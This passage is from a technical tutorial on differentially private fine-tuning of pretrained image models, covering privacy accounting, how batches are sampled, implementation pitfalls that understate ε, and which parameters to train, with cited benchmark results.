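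The convention δ = 1/N makes small datasets look better protected than they are. With one image per class of CIFAR-10, N is 10 and δ is 0.1, which in the worst case allows one of the ten images to be exposed. Recomputing with the same accountant at δ = 10⁻⁵ raises the stated ε from 8 to 15.8, and the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ in the definition of differential privacy from about 3,000 to about 7 million. With 50,000 images, 1/N is already 2 × 10⁻⁵, so ε barely changes.

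The rows with 5,000 images match the running example in size. In those rows, a result that Tobaben and colleagues label ε = 1 has ε ≈ 1.13 under the tighter accountant at the running example's δ, so the comparison is still fair to within about 13%. The Rényi figures in the table are about 7 to 8% above the PRV figures in most rows, which is consistent with the 1.09 against 1.00 calculated by hand. In the last row, the tighter accountant lowers ε slightly more than the smaller δ raises it, so ε falls slightly below 1.

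The same effect is visible along the curve of a single run. The full-batch run with μ = 0.268 has all of these guarantees at once:

| δ | ε | δ × 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 (1/N) | 0.78 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.14 | 0.005 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1.50 | 0.000005 |

Published conventions for δ vary. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, mention both δ = 1/N^c with c above 1 and cryptographically small values. Tobaben and colleagues used c = 1.1 in their federated experiments, in which many users train a model together. For small N, this is close to 1/N. With 5,000 images, it gives δ = 8.5 × 10⁻⁵, and the last column of the table would be 0.43.

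Reducing δ requires little extra noise. At a fixed ε of 1, moving from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ raises the full-batch σ from 37.3 to about 42, an increase of 13%. For a dataset of a few thousand images, 10⁻⁵ is a sensible upper limit and 10⁻⁶ is practical. Whoever sets up the run should fix δ before looking at any ε. When a study compares datasets of different sizes, using one δ small enough for the largest keeps the ε values comparable.

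### Reporting a Gaussian-DP parameter instead

Gomez and colleagues argue that the field should stop reporting one ε at one δ. They give two reasons.

Comparing ε between runs that use different δ can give the wrong privacy ranking. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ (μ = 1.26) is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ (μ = 1.31), since a smaller μ means stronger privacy.

A single (ε, δ) pair also omits most of the information the accountant computes. Their example is a CIFAR-10 run by De and colleagues at ε = 8 (σ = 9.4, q ≈ 0.33, 2,000 steps). Consider an attacker who tests whether an image was in the training set and accepts a false alarm rate of 10%. The (ε, δ) pair alone guarantees only that the attacker detects at most 99.95% of the training images, which is almost no protection. The whole curve for the same run lowers that bound to 61%.

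One proposal is to report μ instead. A numerical accountant first computes the entire privacy curve, and the procedure then finds the smallest μ for which the run is provably μ-GDP. Unlike the central limit formula, this gives a valid bound even when the curve isn't quite Gaussian. For the CIFAR-10 run, the bound is μ = 1.57. The central limit formula gives 1.56 with the same settings, so the approximation was good here, but we need the computed bound to know that.

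An optional last step is to check how closely μ describes the run's privacy. Gomez and colleagues measure this with the regret, which is the distance between the run's exact trade-off of false alarms against misses and the Gaussian trade-off given by μ. If the regret is below 0.01, μ overstates an attacker's best possible advantage (detection rate minus false alarm rate) by at most two percentage points. The regret was about 0.001 in the CIFAR-10 run. Their rule of thumb is that it stays below 0.01 for any DP-SGD run with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps. A 100-step run is outside that rule and needs the check, which takes seconds.

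At δ = 10⁻⁵, their conversion table gives these equivalents:

| ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | μ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 1.67 |

In the running example, μ = 0.268, so an attack with a 1% false alarm rate detects at most 2.0% of the training images. The bound from ε = 1 alone was 2.7%. At a 10% false alarm rate, the bounds are 15.5% from μ and 27% from ε.

The case for reporting μ is strong for DP-SGD, where the fit is usually close. It is weaker for methods with only one known (ε, δ) pair, because some mechanisms with such a guarantee have no finite μ. Most published results and most rules about acceptable budgets also still use ε. Researchers can report both, along with σ, q, T, the accountant and the adjacency rule. These settings matter more than either summary, because ε at one δ does not determine ε at another. Tobaben and colleagues could recompute their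 tables only because they had every run's settings.

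## Drawing batches the way the accountant assumes

In the running example, a σ of about 3.94 gives ε = 1 only if every image enters every batch independently with probability 0.1, which is called Poisson subsampling. Most data loaders instead shuffle the 5,000 images once per epoch and split them into ten batches of 500. Both methods use each image once in ten steps on average, but shuffling is faster and keeps the batches the same size. Many people therefore train with shuffled batches and report the ε for Poisson subsampling, which can be far too low. Abadi and colleagues described this practice in 2016, and De and colleagues followed it in 2022.

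### How equal batches give an image away

Subsampling lowers ε because an observer does not know which batches contain the image. With Poisson subsampling, even an observer who knows every other image in every batch does not know this, because each image's inclusion is a separate random draw. If 5,000 images are instead shuffled into ten batches of 500, the same observer can find the image, because it must be in the only batch with 499 other images.

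A real observer sees noisy sums, not lists of images, but the sums can reveal the batch too. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one parameter and C = 1. The image in question has a clipped gradient of +1, and all the others have −1. Before noise, an ordinary batch of b images sums to −b. The batch with the image sums to −b + 2, or to −b + 1 if a blank with zero gradient replaces the image. The observer gets one noisy sum per batch and checks whether the largest exceeds −b by more than some cutoff.

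In one epoch of 10,000 batches at σ = 0.4, the largest sum passes a cutoff of 2.2 in 31% of runs with the image and 0.15% of runs with the blank. At ε = 4, multiplying the blank's rate by $e^{\varepsilon}$ = 54.6 accounts for only 8.4 of the 31 percentage points. δ must cover the rest, so it is at least 0.22. The Poisson accountant gives a δ of about 0.00001.

For their main comparison, Chua and colleagues fixed δ at 10⁻⁶ and again used one epoch of 10,000 steps. The last column below is for batches in a fixed, known order. Its value at σ = 1.3 comes from the Gaussian formula with μ = 1/σ.

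| σ | Poisson: ε is at most | Shuffled: ε is at least | Fixed order: ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.96 | 10.99 | 11.00 |
| 1.3 | 0.031 | 0.26 | 3.6 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling protects the image only slightly better than a fixed order. At σ = 1.3, the true ε for shuffling lies between 0.26 and 3.6, and nobody has a tight accountant to narrow that range. At very large ε, the ranking reverses and Poisson subsampling gives a weaker guarantee than even a fixed order, because an image can land in several batches of the same epoch.

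*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the lower bound to several epochs. It distinguishes loaders that reshuffle every epoch from loaders that shuffle once and keep the order. With a fixed order, E epochs leak as much in this example as a single epoch with noise multiplier σ/√E. For the running example, with σ = 3.94 and 10 epochs, the equivalent noise multiplier is 3.94/√10 = 1.25, and the same cutoff test shows that ε is at least 3.2 instead of 1.

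Ignoring the shuffle gives a safe upper bound on ε, since shuffling never makes a run less private than a fixed order. Ten epochs in fixed order have μ = √10/3.94 = 0.80, which gives ε = 3.4. Guaranteeing ε = 1 this way requires σ = √10/0.268 = 11.8, three times the noise Poisson subsampling needs.

### Audits of shuffled training

If the loader reshuffles every epoch, the running example probably leaks much less than 3.4. The evidence comes from Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*. They audited shuffled DP-SGD, which means that they ran it many times with and without a chosen record and derived a lower bound on ε from how well an attack told the runs apart. They took 101 combinations of σ, steps per epoch and epochs from De and colleagues and from a paper on language models by Li and colleagues. In two thirds of them, the audit found substantially more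 leakage than the Poisson ε allows. These are the largest gaps for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | σ | Steps per epoch | Epochs | Poisson ε | Audited ε, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.00 | 11 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 | 1.00 | 440 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (text) | 0.79 | 117 | 10 | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 781 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |

The CIFAR-10 row is closest to the running example, with few steps per epoch and a large σ, and its gap is only 2%. The gap seems to be smaller for small image collections trained with large batches. But an audit gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss, so the true gap could be larger.

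The attacker in these audits controls the gradients of all records, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues also tested weaker attackers on real training runs. One could insert its own gradients for the target and for one record in each of the other batches. On a small network trained on images of clothing at a nominal ε of 1, the audit with this attacker gave a lower bound on ε of 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. The weakest attacker could insert only the target's gradient, and its estimates stayed below the nominal ε in every setting. An ordinary image among ordinary images may therefore still have about the protection that the Poisson ε implies, but the published guarantee is false for many shuffled runs because a reported ε is a claim about the worst case.

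### Poisson batches with a maximum size

The simplest remedy is to draw Poisson batches. With 5,000 images in memory, this takes one random number per image at each step. The program can split a batch that is too large for the processor into smaller chunks, as long as it clips each image's gradient separately and adds the noise once, after the last chunk.

Varying batch sizes are a nuisance on hardware and compilers that require fixed shapes. *Scalable DP-SGD* gives a procedure for this case:

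1. Choose a maximum size somewhat above the expected batch size.
2. Draw a Poisson batch.
3. If it is too small, fill it up with dummy examples of weight zero. They leave the sum unchanged and cost no privacy.
4. If it is too large, keep a subset of the maximum size.
5. Divide by the expected size, as before.

Dropping images in item 4 makes the run deviate from what the accountant assumes, and the simplest correction adds the probability of that to δ:

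$$\delta_{\text{total}}=\delta+T\,(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\Pr[\text{batch size}>\text{maximum}].$$

In the running example, batch sizes have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 21. Setting the maximum at 640 adds roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ to δ, which is negligible next to the δ of 10⁻⁵. Setting it at 600 adds about 7 × 10⁻⁴, seventy times that δ, although a batch exceeds 600 only about twice in a million steps. The simple correction therefore wastes some computation, here on 140 places that are usually empty.

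*Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) reduces the waste. If the program drops images at random from an oversized batch, at worst the target replaces another image and the sum changes by up to 2C instead of C, whereas the simple correction treats every oversized batch as a complete failure of privacy. Ganesh's accountant mixes two privacy loss distributions, the usual one for steps without truncation and one with doubled sensitivity for the rest, weighted by how often each occurs. With a maximum batch size of 600, truncation is so rare that ε should hardly change. The result depends on the dataset size, so Ganesh advises caution under add/remove adjacency, particularly when the run is one of several computations on the same data.

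Poisson batches do not seem to reduce accuracy. Chua and colleagues trained models to predict clicks on a dataset of about 46 million advertisements, using either truncated Poisson batches or shuffled ones, and at equal σ the models performed about equally well. Shuffling did better in training without privacy, perhaps because Poisson subsampling leaves about 37% of the examples unused in a single epoch. Over the ten epochs of the running example, the chance that an image is never used is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000.

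### Random allocation

Random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, keeps one advantage of shuffling by using every image exactly once per epoch. At the start of an epoch, the sampler independently assigns each image to a random one of the ten steps. Batch sizes vary, so knowing the steps of all the other images reveals nothing about the step of the last one. A more general version assigns each image to a random k of t steps.

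Unlike shuffling, this scheme has a known worst case that accountants can compute with. The observer has to distinguish pure noise in all M steps of an epoch from noise with a shift of 1/σ in one randomly chosen step. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) credits Feldman and Shenfeld with an efficient 2026 accountant that uses the privacy loss distribution. In an earlier paper, they had proved that random allocation is at least as private as Poisson subsampling at a slightly higher sampling rate.

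The closed formula of van Dijk and Ertan needs no numerical software but is much looser. In their example with σ = 1, the formula requires about 1.14 million steps and 11.4 million records to guarantee that no attack's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than one percentage point. Their theorem's conditions fail for an epoch of ten steps at σ = 3.94, so the running example needs a numerical accountant.

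Che and Xu (2026), in *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, work out when the result from an ordinary Poisson accountant with q = 0.1 is valid for random allocation. Over 100 steps, Poisson subsampling uses an image ten times on average, but about ten of the 5,000 images end up in 20 or more batches. Random allocation uses every image exactly ten times. This favours random allocation, because large privacy losses come mostly from images that are used often. Che and Xu prove that random allocation's Rényi divergence is no larger than that of Poisson subsampling at the same rate, for every whole-number order from 2 upwards. The proof covers the direction in which an output points to the image's presence.

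Random allocation can be less private than Poisson subsampling for outputs that suggest an image is absent from the dataset. Under Poisson subsampling, an image in the dataset may never enter a batch. In one epoch of ten steps this has probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so no output can be more than 1/0.35 = 2.9 times as likely without the image as with it. The privacy loss in this direction therefore never exceeds log 2.9 = 1.05, and δ is exactly zero at any larger ε. Random allocation always uses the image, so its loss has no such limit and its δ stays above zero.

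These probabilities can be tiny, but they matter when an accountant combines epochs, because composition requires the substitute to be at least as bad at every threshold. Che and Xu conclude that a privacy loss distribution computed for Poisson subsampling is not a valid substitute. The same is true of Rényi orders below 3/2 when there are many steps. Valid choices are a Poisson accountant at Feldman and Shenfeld's slightly higher rate, or an accountant written for random allocation.

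Random allocation is still no less private than Poisson subsampling at ordinary settings. Che and Xu cite a comparison by Dong and Özgür in which random allocation matched or beat Poisson subsampling in every configuration, all with δ of at most 4 × 10⁻⁵. For 5,000 images, though, there is little reason to switch from Poisson subsampling, because its batches are easy to draw and its accountants are older and better tested.

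### Dividing by the wrong batch size

Some programs turn the noisy sum into an average by dividing it by the number of images they actually drew. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual ε then no longer applies, even with Poisson batches, because the standard analysis treats the noisy sum as the output and leaves out the division.

Suppose the image joins a batch of 500 others. The program then divides by 501 instead of 500, which shrinks the noise by 0.2% in every coordinate. This change is too small to detect in a single noise value, but the head in the running example has 76,900 parameters, and that many values are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 0.25%. For an observer who knows the other 500 images, this one step gives evidence equivalent to μ ≈ 0.78, while the budget for the whole run is μ = 0.268. This evidence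 grows with the number of trained parameters, whereas the standard guarantee does not depend on that number.

Wang and colleagues' proof assumes the observer knows which images are in the batch, so their guarantee may overstate the leak when q is below 1. A weak guarantee alone also doesn't show that an implementation violates the standard one. But they also audited four published implementations on small datasets, and all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows.

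Van Dijk and Ertan note that averaging by a public constant does not affect privacy, but Wang and colleagues object that the expected batch size, Nq, is often not a constant. If the program computes Nq from the dataset, adding an image changes N from 5,000 to 5,001 and the noise by 0.02%, this time in every step. Over 100 steps that again amounts to μ ≈ 0.78, or an ε of about 3.3 from the noise level alone. Wang and colleagues found that Opacus 0.13.0 divides by the realized size, versions 0.14.0 to 1.4 by Nq, and version 1.5 by Nq rounded down. Rounding can make the difference in noise larger. With q = 0.1, a dataset of 5,000 images gives 500 and one of 4,999 gives 499, so the noise differs by 0.2% in every step, and over the run an observer could tell the two datasets apart almost with certainty.

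The two positions are compatible. Nq reveals the size of the dataset, which matters only if that size is secret. To avoid the problem, one can either hard-code the divisor as 500, or declare the dataset size public and use an adjacency rule that keeps it the same. Neither fix helps a program that divides by the realized batch size.

### Keeping to one adjacency rule

Add/remove adjacency changes the dataset size N by one. This suits Poisson subsampling but not shuffling into equal batches, because removing one image from 5,000 leaves too few for ten batches of 500. Papers on shuffling therefore use either replace-one adjacency or zero-out adjacency, where a blank with zero gradient stands in for the image. For Poisson subsampling, zero-out gives the same ε as add/remove.

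A run that is (ε, δ)-private under zero-out adjacency is $(2\varepsilon,\ \delta(1+e^{\varepsilon}))$-private under replace-one adjacency, which gives ε = 2 at δ = 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ for the running example. Calibrating the noise under one adjacency rule and stating the guarantee under the other therefore makes the claimed ε wrong by about a factor of two.

The factor of two can also come from the sampler. Some programs draw a fresh random set of exactly 500 images at every step. This resembles Poisson subsampling, but when one image is removed from the dataset, another takes its place in the batch, so the sum can change by 2C instead of C. As Ganesh points out, such a run has the guarantee of a Poisson run with doubled sensitivity. For the running example, the accountant should receive σ = 1.97 instead of 3.94, which gives an ε of more than 2.

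### How small the noise multiplier can be

Ertan and van Dijk prove a limit that explains why small values of σ caused problems in the comparisons above. They consider one epoch of shuffled training with M steps, where M divides N, under zero-out adjacency. The target image's gradient has the full length C. The observer sees every noisy update and knows the batch sizes and the sum of all other clipped gradients in each step. Subtracting what is known leaves the observer with M noise values, one of which is shifted by 1/σ if the target image was in the data.

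The largest of M standard normal values is typically a little below √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is larger than that, the shifted value tends to stick out, and the observer only has to look at the maximum. Hence at least one of these must hold:

$$\sigma\ge\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}\qquad\text{or}\qquad \text{advantage}\ge\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi\ln M}}\right),$$

where the advantage is the best attack's detection rate minus its false alarm rate, and the second expression omits a correction that vanishes quickly as M grows. For M = 390, which is CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, the threshold for σ is 0.29, and below it the advantage is at least 44 percentage points. More data barely helps, since the threshold is still 0.17 at 23 million steps. For Poisson subsampling the threshold is the same, and the bound on the advantage is multiplied by about 0.63, because the image has a chance of about 1/e of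 never being drawn.

In the running example, σ is 3.94, far above the threshold of 0.47 for ten steps per epoch. Exceeding the threshold does not guarantee strong privacy, however. At exactly σ = 0.29, an accountant for the CIFAR-10 case gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 219 after 25. The theorem rules out very small σ but does not establish which larger values are sufficient, and how the limit changes over several epochs is still an open question.

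Ertan and van Dijk also trained models with σ at the threshold. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 fell from 82.2% to 43.4% accuracy after 25 epochs. With batches of 512 and a slightly larger σ of 0.33, it fell only from 79.5% to 61.9%. These results are little guide to what a well-tuned private run achieves, because Ertan and van Dijk used the optimizer settings that were best for training without noise, and they state that they were not aiming for peak accuracy. The noise in an update also depends on σ divided by the batch size. De and colleagues, for instance, offset a σ about thirty times as large with batches of about a third of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The theorem limits privacy at small σ, but the evidence linking it to accuracy comes from an experiment with one training recipe.

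### Telling from the code which scheme a run used

The quickest check is to log which images enter each batch over one epoch. For the running example, the schemes look like this:

| Scheme | Batch sizes | Images unused in an epoch of ten steps | Accounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | vary by about 21 around 500 | about 35% | Poisson accountant |
| Truncated Poisson | the same, up to the maximum | about 35% | Poisson accountant with a correction |
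| Random allocation | vary by about 21 around 500 | none | accountant for random allocation |
| Shuffling | always 500 | none | fixed-order bound |
| Fresh fixed-size sample | always 500 | about 35% | Poisson accountant with σ halved |

Padded batches all have the same length, so the log should count only images with nonzero weight.

In PyTorch, an ordinary `DataLoader` with shuffling on produces shuffled batches rather than Poisson subsamples. Opacus offers Poisson subsampling as an option, so it is worth checking that the option is on. In TensorFlow, `dataset.shuffle(...).batch(...)` also shuffles, and the number passed to `shuffle` sets the buffer size. If the buffer is smaller than the dataset, the loader mixes only nearby images. If `batch` comes before `shuffle`, the same images always share a batch and only the order of the batches changes. Annamalai and colleagues found this reversed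 order in about 290 public code files, compared with 10,800 that used the usual order. Their audits at a nominal ε of 0.1 showed an ε of 0.09 for full shuffling, 0.29 for shuffling in blocks of a tenth of the data, and 1.00 for the reversed order.

The next check is the line of code that divides the noisy sum. It can divide by a fixed number but not by the length of the current batch, and it can use the length of the dataset only if that length is public. The call to the accountant should use the same σ, q and adjacency rule as the training loop.

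A paper's text may not show how batches were sampled. TensorFlow Privacy displays a reminder that its ε assumes Poisson subsampling, but users can still sample another way. Li and colleagues used shuffling but did not mention it in their paper on language models. Annamalai and colleagues discovered it only by reading the code, which used PyTorch's default loader.

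## Choosing the pretrained model and the parameters to train

Two runs with the same σ, q and T have the same ε even if they train different networks or different numbers of weights, but their accuracy can differ greatly. Tobaben and colleagues took two networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned them on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images at ε = 1. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached 23.9% accuracy when they trained all its weights, while a ViT-B/16 reached 53.5% with FiLM.

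### What each option trains

Training only the head leaves the backbone frozen, so an image's features don't change during training. A program can compute them once and store them, unless it randomly crops or flips the images.

FiLM also trains the normalization layers. ViT-B/16 has 25 of these, two in each of its twelve transformer layers and one at the end. Each has 768 scales and 768 offsets, for a total of 38,400 parameters across the 25 layers.

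Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix, adds the product of two thin matrices to it, and trains only those two. For a 768 × 768 matrix and rank 8, the thin matrices are 768 × 8 and 8 × 768. Together they have 12,288 entries, compared with 589,824 in the original. Adapting two attention matrices in each of the twelve layers requires training 294,912 parameters.

Sparse fine-tuning trains a chosen subset of the existing weights, for instance a fifth of them. Full fine-tuning trains everything.

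| Trained in the running example | Parameters | Length of the noise vector, head = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 76,900 | 1 |
| FiLM and head | 115,300 | 1.2 |
| LoRA (rank 8, two matrices per layer) and head | 371,812 | 2.2 |
| A fifth of the backbone and head | about 17.2 million | 15 |
| Whole backbone and head | about 85.9 million | 33 |

### The dimension argument

The noise vector in one step of DP-SGD has a length of about σC√d, where d is the number of trained parameters. The last column is calculated from this formula. The noise vector is therefore 33 times longer in full fine-tuning than in head-only training, while clipping still limits each image's gradient to length C.

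De and colleagues report that several research groups concluded from this that large networks are poorly suited to DP-SGD. In many papers, researchers therefore designed special small architectures or compressed the gradients.

The two networks at the start of this section are evidence against that conclusion. ViT-B/16 has 3.7 times as many parameters as ResNet-50, so with full fine-tuning its noise vector is almost twice as long at the same σ and C. Yet when both were fully fine-tuned at ε = 1, ViT-B/16 reached 41.0% and ResNet-50 reached 23.9%.

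The length of the noise is a poor measure of the damage because noise only hurts in directions where the loss is curved. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, make this precise. Using the form of DP-SGD that divides by C, they approximate the expected fall in the loss from one step as

$$\eta c\lVert G\rVert^2-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(c^2\,G^\top HG+\frac{c^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{B^2}\right).$$

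G is the true average gradient, Σ is the covariance of single-image gradients, and c is the average factor by which clipping rescales them. H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describe the loss's curvature. The noise appears only in the last term, where it multiplies tr(H), the sum of the curvatures over all parameters.

If all d parameters had the same curvature h, tr(H) would be hd, and the damage would grow with the number of parameters, as in the dimension argument. But if the loss is flat in most directions, millions of extra parameters add almost nothing to the trace. Bu and colleagues tracked the trace for a ViT-Base on CIFAR-100. It fell quickly during fine-tuning, but when the model was trained from scratch, it rose within about five epochs and stayed high for dozens more. This would explain why DP-SGD works much better for fine-tuning than for pretraining. The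 formula assumes that clipping barely changes the direction of the batch gradient, which may not be true for every dataset and threshold.

### Head, FiLM and full fine-tuning on ViT-B/16

The number of trained parameters still matters at small ε. These are the accuracies (%) that Tobaben and colleagues found for ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class, as in the running example, although with δ = 1/5,000:

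| Trained | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 49.0 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
| FiLM and head | 53.5 | 83.6 | 90.6 |
| All weights | 41.0 | 84.2 | 89.6 |

At ε = 1, full fine-tuning is clearly worst. FiLM's lead over the head is less certain, because each figure is an average of three runs and the 95% intervals are about ±4 and ±3 points. Full fine-tuning is also less reliable. At ε = 4, it averaged 68.5% ± 16 points, while FiLM averaged 82.0% with an interval of less than one point. Each method's settings came from only 20 trials, so part of full fine-tuning's deficit may come from bad settings rather than the noise.

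The same comparison on VTAB-1k, a benchmark of 19 image tasks with 1,000 training images each, gives these average accuracies at δ = 10⁻³:

| Trained | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 29.4 | 37.5 | 45.7 | 50.8 | 59.9 |
| FiLM and head | 28.8 | 38.0 | 47.1 | 53.6 | 68.9 |
| All weights | 26.1 | 34.3 | 43.8 | 51.8 | 71.3 |

Without privacy, training more weights gives higher accuracy. At ε = 1 the order is exactly reversed, although only about three percentage points separate the best from the worst. FiLM is the most accurate from ε = 2 to ε = 8. At ε = 8, full fine-tuning is already more accurate than training only the head on ViT-B/16, although Tobaben and colleagues summarize their results as showing that full fine-tuning does worst under privacy.

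These averages hide large differences between tasks. Some tasks need little more than a new classifier on top of the pretrained features, while others need different features. Tobaben and colleagues measure this with the transfer difficulty, which compares two accuracies without privacy:

$$\mathrm{TD}=100\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{head}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{all}}}.$$

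CIFAR-100 has 84.2% and 77.6% in the VTAB-1k setting, which gives 7.8. They call values up to 5 low and values above 10 high. Four tasks at ε = 8 show how the best choice changes:

| Task | Transfer difficulty | Head | FiLM and head | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (land use in satellite images) | 1.7 | 91.6 | 91.0 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.8 | 49.9 | 52.9 | 36.2 |
| SVHN (digits in photographs of house numbers) | 52.9 | 35.3 | 52.4 | 44.3 |
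| dSprites (position of a drawn shape) | 71.4 | 9.4 | 29.8 | 37.6 |

On EuroSAT, the pretrained features are already good enough that training more than the head makes no difference. On dSprites, training the head alone is nearly useless, because pretraining a network to recognize objects does little to make it encode their exact positions. The advantage of adapting the backbone disappears when the privacy budget is too small. At ε = 1, all three methods reach only 6 to 8% accuracy on dSprites, where guessing would give about 6%.

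A similar pattern appears when the guarantee covers people instead of images. In federated experiments at ε = 8, training only the head worked best on CIFAR-100 with 500 users, reaching 50.8% accuracy against 41.2% for training all weights. On handwritten characters, a task with high transfer difficulty and 3,400 users, full fine-tuning was more accurate, at 69.7% against 62.6% for the head alone.

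Measuring transfer difficulty takes two non-private training runs on the images, so for a private collection one has to estimate it from a similar public dataset. A low value can also mean that no method learned anything. For example, a dataset of retina scans has a transfer difficulty of only 0.2, but the classifiers predicted the most common class in every setting.

In 2022, De and colleagues found the same crossover with far more data when they fine-tuned a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network, on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100. At ε = 1, training only the head gave 70.3% accuracy and training all layers gave 67.4%. At ε = 8, the figures were 77.6% and 81.8%. The order switched at about ε = 2. Accuracies have risen since then, but it is probably still true that adapting the backbone raises the best accuracy the network could reach, and that a larger privacy budget lets it get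 closer to that limit.

### LoRA and sparse fine-tuning

LoRA and sparse fine-tuning are both meant to adapt the backbone without training all of it. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA with training only the head and with full fine-tuning on chest radiographs, using ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network with 49.5 million parameters. It reports AUROC as a percentage. This is the probability that an image with a given finding scores higher than one without it, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

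LoRA beat full fine-tuning in eleven of twelve combinations of dataset, privacy budget and starting weights, by 4.3 points on average. Training only the head beat full fine-tuning in ten, by 2.1 points on average. LoRA helped most when the pretrained network was a poor match, adding 10.0 points for a network pretrained on ordinary photographs and 2.6 for one pretrained on radiographs. As with FiLM, adapting the network with few parameters thus seems to help more than the added noise hurts, though the methods might rank differently on a vision transformer.

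Sparse fine-tuning raises the question of which weights to train. Choosing them by looking at the private images uses privacy budget. Makni, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA*, do it as follows:

1. Train the head and the bias terms with DP-SGD for ten epochs, because the gradients of a network with an untrained head say little about which weights matter.
2. For one epoch, stop updating. Clip each image's gradient as usual, take absolute values, add them up and add the usual noise.
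3. Sum the result over each row of each weight matrix. The noise partly cancels within a row, so the ranking of rows is more reliable than a ranking of single weights.
4. Keep the top 20% of rows in each layer and train those, with the head and biases, for the remaining epochs.

The selection costs exactly as much privacy as one epoch of training, so the accountant needs no change. Makni and colleagues tested this on DeiT, a family of vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100 at ε = 2, with all 50,000 training images:

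| Trained | DeiT Tiny | DeiT Small | DeiT Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 58.1 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| Last layer and biases | 69.5 | 75.3 | 78.2 |
| SPARTA, 20% of rows | 69.6 | 75.9 | 79.9 |
| All weights | 61.2 | 71.2 | 78.2 |

Full fine-tuning trails SPARTA by 8.4 points in the Tiny model but by only 1.7 in the Base model, which has about fifteen times as many parameters. The dimension argument implies the opposite, that full fine-tuning should fall furthest behind in the largest network.

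The choice of weights to train matters less than one might expect. Selecting those with the largest pretrained values, which uses none of the privacy budget, gave 79.6% accuracy on DeiT Base. In a separate test with a small convolutional network at ε = 1, random selection reached 77.8%, SPARTA 78.8%, and selection from exact, non-private gradients 79.3%.

The weak results from training only the last layer probably reflect the settings. Makni and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for every method, and the last layer of DeiT Base improved by only 0.3 points between ε = 2 and ε = 8. If noise had been the main problem, quadrupling the privacy budget should have helped more. Tobaben and colleagues tuned the learning rate, started from a model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and got 87.0% at ε = 2 by training only the head on the same number of images.

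For the running example, FiLM with the head is the best-supported choice. It had the highest measured accuracy at ε = 1 in the closest experiment, and it adds only about a fifth to the length of the noise. The head alone is a reasonable second choice, especially when computing time is short. Full fine-tuning makes sense at larger ε or with much more data. Trying all of them on the private images is a hyperparameter search, which itself uses some of the privacy budget.

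### Why stronger backbones lose less

Suppose that noise adds an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation s to each weight of the head. The score of a class is the dot product of its weights and the image's features x, so the error in the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2·s‖x‖. If s‖x‖ is 1, the noise puts a rival class ahead of the correct one with probability 1.7% when the correct class led by 3, and 24% when it led by 1. A backbone that separates the classes widely gives most images a large lead, so the same noise changes fewer predictions.

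Good features also make training easier. In the running example, an expected batch of 500 has about five images of each class. If images of the same class have nearly the same features, their gradients point in nearly the same direction and add up, while the gradients from scattered features partly cancel. The head's gradient also shrinks as the errors in the predicted probabilities shrink, so clipping distorts the update less once the network classifies images confidently and correctly.

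Zhao, Yutong and Wang (2025), in *Why Does Private Fine-Tuning Resist Differential Privacy Noise?*, studied this directly in vision transformers. They fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on part of CIFAR-10 and measured how well each intermediate layer separated the classes. The noise badly degraded the features when the hyperparameters were poorly chosen, but did little harm with well-chosen ones, even at strict privacy levels. So even a good backbone can be damaged if the run also trains it. Freezing the backbone removes that risk, but the model must then use the pretrained features as they are. CIFAR-10 is also an easy case, with a transfer difficulty of only 1.0.

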